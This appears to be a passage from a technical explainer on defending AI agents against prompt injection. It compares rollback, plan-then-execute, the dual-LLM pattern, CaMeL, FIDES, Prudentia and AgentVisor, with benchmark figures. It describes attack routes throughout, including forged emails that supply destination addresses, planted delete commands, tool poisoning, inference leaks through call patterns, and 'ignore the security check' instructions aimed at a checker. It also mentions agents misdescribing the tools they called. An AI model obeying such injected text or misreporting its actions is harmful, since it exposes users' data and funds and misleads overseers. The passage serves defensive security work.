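Snapshots, which are copies of stored data from a particular time, can also undo unwanted edits. With nightly snapshots, the user loses at most a day's work if somebody notices the bad edits before the system discards the last good copy. The storage system should make the snapshots and keep them where the agent's credentials don't work, so that a wrong call can't delete the copies along with the originals.

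Keeping copies for longer can greatly reduce the expected loss. In the earlier example, a bin that emptied after 30 days left a 5% chance that nobody would notice in time, for an average cost of about $1,050 per successful attack. If year-long snapshots cut that chance to 0.5%, the average cost would be

0.995 × $50 + 0.005 × $20,000 ≈ $150

Delaying an action gives people time to cancel it. The posting tool could hold each file for 15 minutes and send a notice to the user's phone. The notice has to come from the tool, because a fooled agent may leave the action out of its reply. A short delay doesn't help if the agent works overnight and nobody sees the notice, so the tool might hold those files until morning.

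Limits on total quantity restrict how much damage a mistake can do before someone notices it. If the assistant could also pay bills, a limit of $500 per payment wouldn't stop an attacker from requesting 20 payments. With a total limit of $1,000 a day, an attack that went unnoticed for three days could cost at most $3,000. Similarly, a limit of 20 deletions an hour would restrict how many files could be lost before someone noticed.

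People need logs to find out which actions to undo. OpenAI recommends recording who started the task, which agent acted, the action and its destination, who approved it, and what changed. To reverse a change to a supplier's bank details, people also need the log to include the old account number. The agent's own report isn't a substitute for the log because, as Hao and Tan point out, agents can omit or misdescribe the tools they called.

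Stopping a hijacked agent and cancelling its access are separate steps. An access token that the agent has already passed to another service may still work after the agent is stopped, and work already under way may continue if the company only cancels the token. OpenAI recommends practising both steps before giving an agent broad freedom.

### What no rollback can undo

Restoring a system only changes data that the company controls. Once a file, a message or money has gone to somebody else, the company can only try to reduce the harm:

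| Effect | What the company can still do | What it can't reverse |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant posts the sales forecast | Ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient has read or copied it |
| The assistant reveals a password | Replace the password | Anything the attacker did with it first |
| The assistant emails a false statement to a customer | Send a correction | Decisions the customer has already made |
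| An agent pays a false invoice | Ask the bank to recall the payment | The loss, if the money has moved on |
| An agent renews a contract | Negotiate or cancel | Any obligation that has already taken effect |

Reading can cause irreversible harm too. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer records and drafts replies. Requiring approval before it sends a reply doesn't undo the reading, and the agent may have another way to disclose what it read.

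The company has to prevent these effects before the call runs. It can keep the data out of the agent's reach, restrict where the agent can send things, or hold the action until somebody has checked it.

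## Designs that keep untrusted data from deciding tool calls

A user who asks the office assistant to summarise today's mail has in effect settled which tools the job needs. The assistant must read the inbox, and it has no reason to delete anything. Several designs therefore fix what the agent may do before any model with tool access reads outside text. The stronger ones also record where each value came from. A stranger's words can still appear in the summary, but they can't determine the next tool call. Computer scientists have attached security labels to data for similar purposes since the 1970s.

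### Planning before reading

In a plan-then-execute design, the model writes a list of steps from the user's request alone, and the software allows only those steps. The plan for the mail summary is to read today's inbox and then write the summary. An email with instructions to delete the forecasts folder may still fool the model, but the software rejects the delete call because it isn't in the plan.

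The plan fixes the steps but not the values used in them. If the user asks the assistant to post the forecast to the web address in their manager's email, the plan is to read the inbox, find the address and post the file. A forged email can supply the address without changing any of those steps, which is why planning first gave little protection against false data in the July 2026 tests by Choi and colleagues. A planner could fix the values too, but then the assistant couldn't use anything it found while carrying out the plan.

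*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) applies several such designs to ten applications, from simple operating-system assistants to software engineering agents. One design, map-reduce, limits what a single malicious document can affect. In the example Willison recounts, an agent has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounting department. A separate sub-agent reads each file and returns only yes or no, and the system sends the files marked yes. Instructions in a malicious file could cause that file to be sent to accounting, but they couldn't change the answer for any other file.

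### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes values between them. The assistant would summarise an email like this:

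1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1, and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the real text into the request, and the quarantined model writes the summary.
3. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and reports that the step is finished.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to display $VAR2 to the user.

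If the email contains a command to delete a folder, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. It might copy the command into the summary, but the summary goes to the screen and never to the privileged model. As an exception, Willison lets the controller pass the privileged model a result that the controller can check exactly, such as one category from a fixed list.

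Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and its protection fails if a programming mistake lets outside text reach the privileged model. The quarantined model's summary can also deceive the person reading it. An attacker could make that model encode private text as a meaningless-looking string and tell the user to paste it into a website.

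Two years later, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) described another gap, which researchers at Google DeepMind had found. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model must read the notes to extract it. If an attacker has planted text there, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model, which never reads the attack, will send the document to that address.

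The two-model design stops an outsider from choosing the tool but not from filling in its arguments. When Choi and colleagues ran it on GPT-5.2 without further checks, 25.0% of their false-data attacks succeeded, about half the rate for an agent with no added defence.

### CaMeL: a program with labelled values

The DeepMind researchers addressed this gap with CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language. For the mail summary, a program of this kind might read:

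```
emails  = read_inbox(date="today")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
show_to_user(summary)
```

A purpose-built interpreter runs the program line by line and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Strangers may have written part of `emails`, so the interpreter tags that value as untrusted. `summary` gets the same tag because the quarantined model made it from `emails`. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. A sensible policy would allow any value in a summary for the user, so the user gets the summary.

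Suppose one of the emails contains a command to delete the forecasts folder. The interpreter can delete the folder only by running a line that calls the delete tool, and the program has no such line. The privileged model wrote the program before the email entered the system, and the quarantined model can't add to it, so the command can't trigger a call however the attacker words it.

The policy check matters more when outside data has to supply an argument. If the user asks the assistant to post the forecast to the address in the manager's email, the program becomes:

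```
emails  = read_inbox(date="today")
address = quarantined_model("Find the address my manager sent", emails)
post_file("Sales forecast", address)
```

Here `address` is untrusted because it came from the inbox. If the policy lets the posting tool use only addresses that the user typed or has already approved, the interpreter stops before the last line and asks the user. This catches an address from a forged email because the tag depends on the value's route through the program, not how convincing it looks. The interpreter also stops for the manager's genuine address, because that came from the inbox too.

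The method works only if every step preserves the tags. Choi and colleagues found that CaMeL's normal mode dropped them when the quarantined model extracted a value, and 23.1% of false-data attacks succeeded. They attributed this to a bug and reported it. The strict mode, which stopped every attack in their test, also tracks how data affects a program through its conditions. For example, if a program deletes a folder only when the quarantined model reports that an email is urgent, the email's content determines whether the folder is deleted, even though it supplies none of the tool call's arguments.

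Strict mode completed only 36.5% of harmless tasks, perhaps partly because Choi and colleagues had extended the policies to cover unsafe data in the final answer.

Splitting the work between two models, as CaMeL does, could also save money and protect privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper than the privileged one. Willison notes that it might run on the user's own machine, in which case the company providing the privileged model would never receive the contents of the emails.

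### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

A CaMeL program can't adapt its plan to what the tools return. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop and lets the planning model decide each step as it goes. It gives every value two labels:

- The trust label is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted). Anything made from both kinds of data is untrusted, written T ⊔ U = U.
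- The secrecy label is the set of people who may read the value. Only people who may read both *x* and *y* may read something made from them, so R(*x*, *y*) = R(*x*) ∩ R(*y*).

For example, if the user, their manager and the finance director may read the sales forecast, and the user, the manager and Alice may read a staffing memo, only the user and the manager may read a summary of both.

Two policies use these labels. The first allows a consequential call, such as a deletion, only if the decision to make it came from trusted data. The second allows the agent to send data only to people who are allowed to read it. This wouldn't prevent an injection by itself, but it would limit its effects. A malicious email might get the summary sent at the wrong moment, but only to the user or the manager.

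When a tool returns data that is less trusted than the current context, FIDES hides the data in a variable, much as Willison's controller does. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it or have a quarantined model process it. The planning model can also open the variable, but then the whole context becomes untrusted, and the first policy blocks later consequential calls.

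When the planning model needs only a little information from untrusted data, a policy can compromise by letting it read a very short answer from the quarantined model. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check for meeting requests and add any to the calendar. The quarantined model can report whether there are any with a yes or no, which is a single bit and too small to hold an instruction, so the policy may let the planning model read it. The quarantined model then extracts the time and guests into a variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the planning model reading it. An attacker could still cause a false meeting with the wrong guests, but couldn't turn the request into a deletion.

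Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By the benchmark's count, 160 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 3 against FIDES with its policies on. The researchers lowered these figures to 152 and 0 after checking the attacks by hand. They discounted some attacks because a policy had blocked the call, and others because the attack only changed some text without redirecting the agent. A user who received the altered text might still consider the attack successful.

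The table gives the share of harmless tasks each agent completed. The second column gives the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the data contains.

| Setting | Steps depend on the data | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
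| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The researchers report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent with the same policy checks. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, compared with about 84% for the unprotected agent. The gap was largest in banking and Slack, where many tasks can't be planned in advance. In travel, much of the gap arose because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the basic agent with checks grew to 16%.

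The test also made labelling easier than it would be in practice. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targets it. A developer labelling a company's real tools has no list of targeted fields and could overlook one that an attacker can write to.

### "Do what Alice's email asks"

Some requests leave the important decision to the data. Costa and colleagues define the difference precisely. Write *S*(*d*) for the set of call sequences that would complete a task when the data is *d*. The task is data independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

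⋂ S(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible *d*

The mail summary is data independent because reading the inbox, summarising it in quarantine and showing the result works for any inbox. The right calls for "Do what Alice's email asks" depend on the email. Alice might want a meeting on Friday, or she might want the assistant to delete last year's drafts, and no single sequence of calls does both. The privileged model therefore can't write the program without learning what the email says.

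If the policy treats Alice's email like any other, the assistant can read it but must ask the user before every consequential call. The developer could instead let the quarantined model choose one task from a fixed list, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding a message. Someone would then have to decide which tasks an email may trigger, and these probably shouldn't include deletion.

The developer could also decide to trust Alice. FIDES's model allows a trust label that lists everyone who may have written a piece of data, and combining data merges the lists. An email Alice wrote would carry the label {Alice}, and one that also includes a stranger's text would carry {Alice, stranger}. A policy could then permit a deletion only when every name on the label is the user's or Alice's.

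This policy needs accurate labels. A mail server can often authenticate the sender's address, but it can't tell whether Alice pasted in a paragraph from somebody else or whether an attacker has taken over her account. Even if she wrote every word herself, the user may not want to let her delete their files. Somebody has to decide what Alice is allowed to do before the software can enforce it.

AgentDojo's banking setting contains similar tasks, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to pay a bill. FIDES blocked most of them. Costa and colleagues count these as intended failures, which is correct under their policy, but the user's request is still not carried out.

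### Asking the user once

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES to handle such requests with fewer interruptions. Its agent, Prudentia, can ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data before opening it. If the user agrees, the software relabels the data as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten separate calls.

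Prudentia's planning model also receives the policy for each tool, so it can avoid steps that would need approval. Before opening a variable, it must explain why that is necessary and list the calls it expects to make next.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons made these designs look worse than they are. They propose a measure called TCR@*k*:

TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with at most *k* approvals each) ÷ (all tasks)

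Earlier studies reported the protected agent's score at *k* = 0, where every call that broke a policy was blocked. They compared it with an unprotected agent that could make any call, as if someone had approved them all. For a fairer comparison, the researchers had the unprotected agent ask for approval before each consequential call, as many commercial agents do. The results below are for OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, averaged over five runs.

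| Agent | Approvals needed in all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that always asks | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, but Prudentia completed slightly fewer of the tasks with approvals (73.2% against 75.7%).

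The argument is convincing for users who review each call. But many users of coding agents skip approval prompts, so the ordinary agent completes its tasks without interruption, and the protected agent would be less convenient for them.

Endorsement also concentrates the risk in one decision. A user who endorses Alice's email after skimming it also endorses any line they missed, and the assistant can then act on that line without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop any harmful action, so their AgentDojo results include no measured attacks. That assumption is optimistic, since few testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a clearly dangerous command.

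They did measure attacks on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated GitLab and Reddit websites. Across four OpenAI models, the attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6–61.1% of cases and never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks with every model, because the injected text often confused the ordinary agent. The test was close to a best case for Prudentia, since users only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither task requires the planning model to read what strangers have written.

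Kolluri and colleagues say that designs of this kind have used more tokens than defences based on training or detection. On WASP, however, Prudentia needed about as many turns as the ordinary agent, averaging 5.6–8.5 per task compared with 5.5–8.6.

### AgentVisor: a checker that doesn't read the email

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, describe a system from April 2026 that gives up the guarantee in return for completing more tasks. The agent works normally and reads outside text, but a second model examines each tool call before it runs. This model receives the system prompt, the user's request and a short record of earlier calls, but not the original text of any email or web page. It makes three checks:

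1. Does the tool suit the assistant's role?
2. Does the call serve the user's request?
3. Do the arguments match the people, files and limits that the user specified?

If a call fails, the checker returns the reason, and the agent gets one chance to revise the call. During indirect attacks, the agent completed 66.7% of users' tasks when it could revise failed calls, compared with 13.3% when Ying and colleagues had the system block them instead.

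On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentVisor cut the success rate of the most effective attack from 45.1% to 0.7%. The agent completed 85% of harmless tasks both with and without it. With the open model GLM-4.7, the same attack's success rate fell from 15.2% to 0.9%. The scores for harmless tasks differ in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that the test used only 40 such tasks. It could easily miss a small drop in performance. AgentVisor increased the average time per task by 41%, from 6.45 to 9.10 seconds, and by 71% under attack, from 6.58 to 11.25 seconds.

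These completion rates are much higher than those of CaMeL or FIDES, but the protection is of a different kind. Ying and colleagues call the second check "Taint", a term from data-flow tracking, but the checker judges whether a call seems to fit the request and doesn't trace where its arguments came from. A fooled agent still writes those arguments, and the software runs a revised call without checking it again.

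The researchers also tested attacks aimed at the checker, such as instructions to ignore the security check, and none succeeded. This was a weaker test than the repeated, adapted attacks that broke 12 published defences. Willison objects to any defence that uses more AI to solve an AI security problem, because attackers can search for the 1% of attacks that a 99% effective filter misses.

### What the guarantee covers

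If their labels and policies are right, CaMeL and FIDES can prevent untrusted text from causing a call that the policy reserves for trusted data, unless the user approves it. Repeated attempts therefore don't help the attacker. A checker like AgentVisor can't offer this guarantee.

However, the guarantee in both designs depends on the user, the planning model and the tools being trustworthy. Tool descriptions go straight to the planning model, so a poisoned description could influence the program before the interpreter runs it. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude tool poisoning from their threat model. Developers can't rely on these designs to make it safe to connect the assistant to an unknown publisher's server.

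False values can still do harm wherever a policy allows them. A FIDES policy might require a trusted recipient for a message but let its text come from a web search, so the right person could receive a false statement. False values can also reach the user. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, because the policies they describe check tool calls but not answers to the user. A user who believes a false summary might delete the folder themselves.

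Information can also leak through the pattern of calls. If the agent opens a certain web page only when the inbox mentions a merger, whoever runs the page can infer from the visit that the inbox mentions one. FIDES controls the direct movement of data but doesn't prevent inferences like this one. Costa and colleagues considered a rule that also prevented such leaks too restrictive, because it would block almost any outgoing call after the agent had read something secret.

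Even when the labels are correct, the model can also make mistakes on its own. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' untrusted descriptions from the model, which changed the password just because one amount was high. This violated no policy because the model had used only trusted data.

Finally, somebody has to write the policies and update them as tools change. The CaMeL paper lists this as a limitation, in a passage that Willison quotes. He adds that after two decades of work involving application security he still hasn't fully mastered the permission system of Amazon's cloud, and that asking ordinary users to think about security policies makes him nervous. He hopes for good defaults and a clear interface. The policy for summarising mail is simple enough to ship as a default, but a policy on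 what Alice may ask for differs from user to user.

### Use in products

In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues wrote that GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's computer-use agent relied on human confirmation before consequential actions. Copilot's chat in Visual Studio Code, for instance, ran read-only tools automatically and asked before using others. The researchers argued that because such products don't record where a call's arguments came from, the products ask for confirmation of many harmless calls and may fail to ask about a dangerous one.

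Some products separate planning from action. In their survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's managed agents in the same trend as CaMeL and AgentVisor. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode resembles AgentVisor's checker, since neither reads the tool results. Neither example involves tracking the origin of each value, which is how CaMeL and FIDES would stop the assistant from posting a forecast to a forged address.
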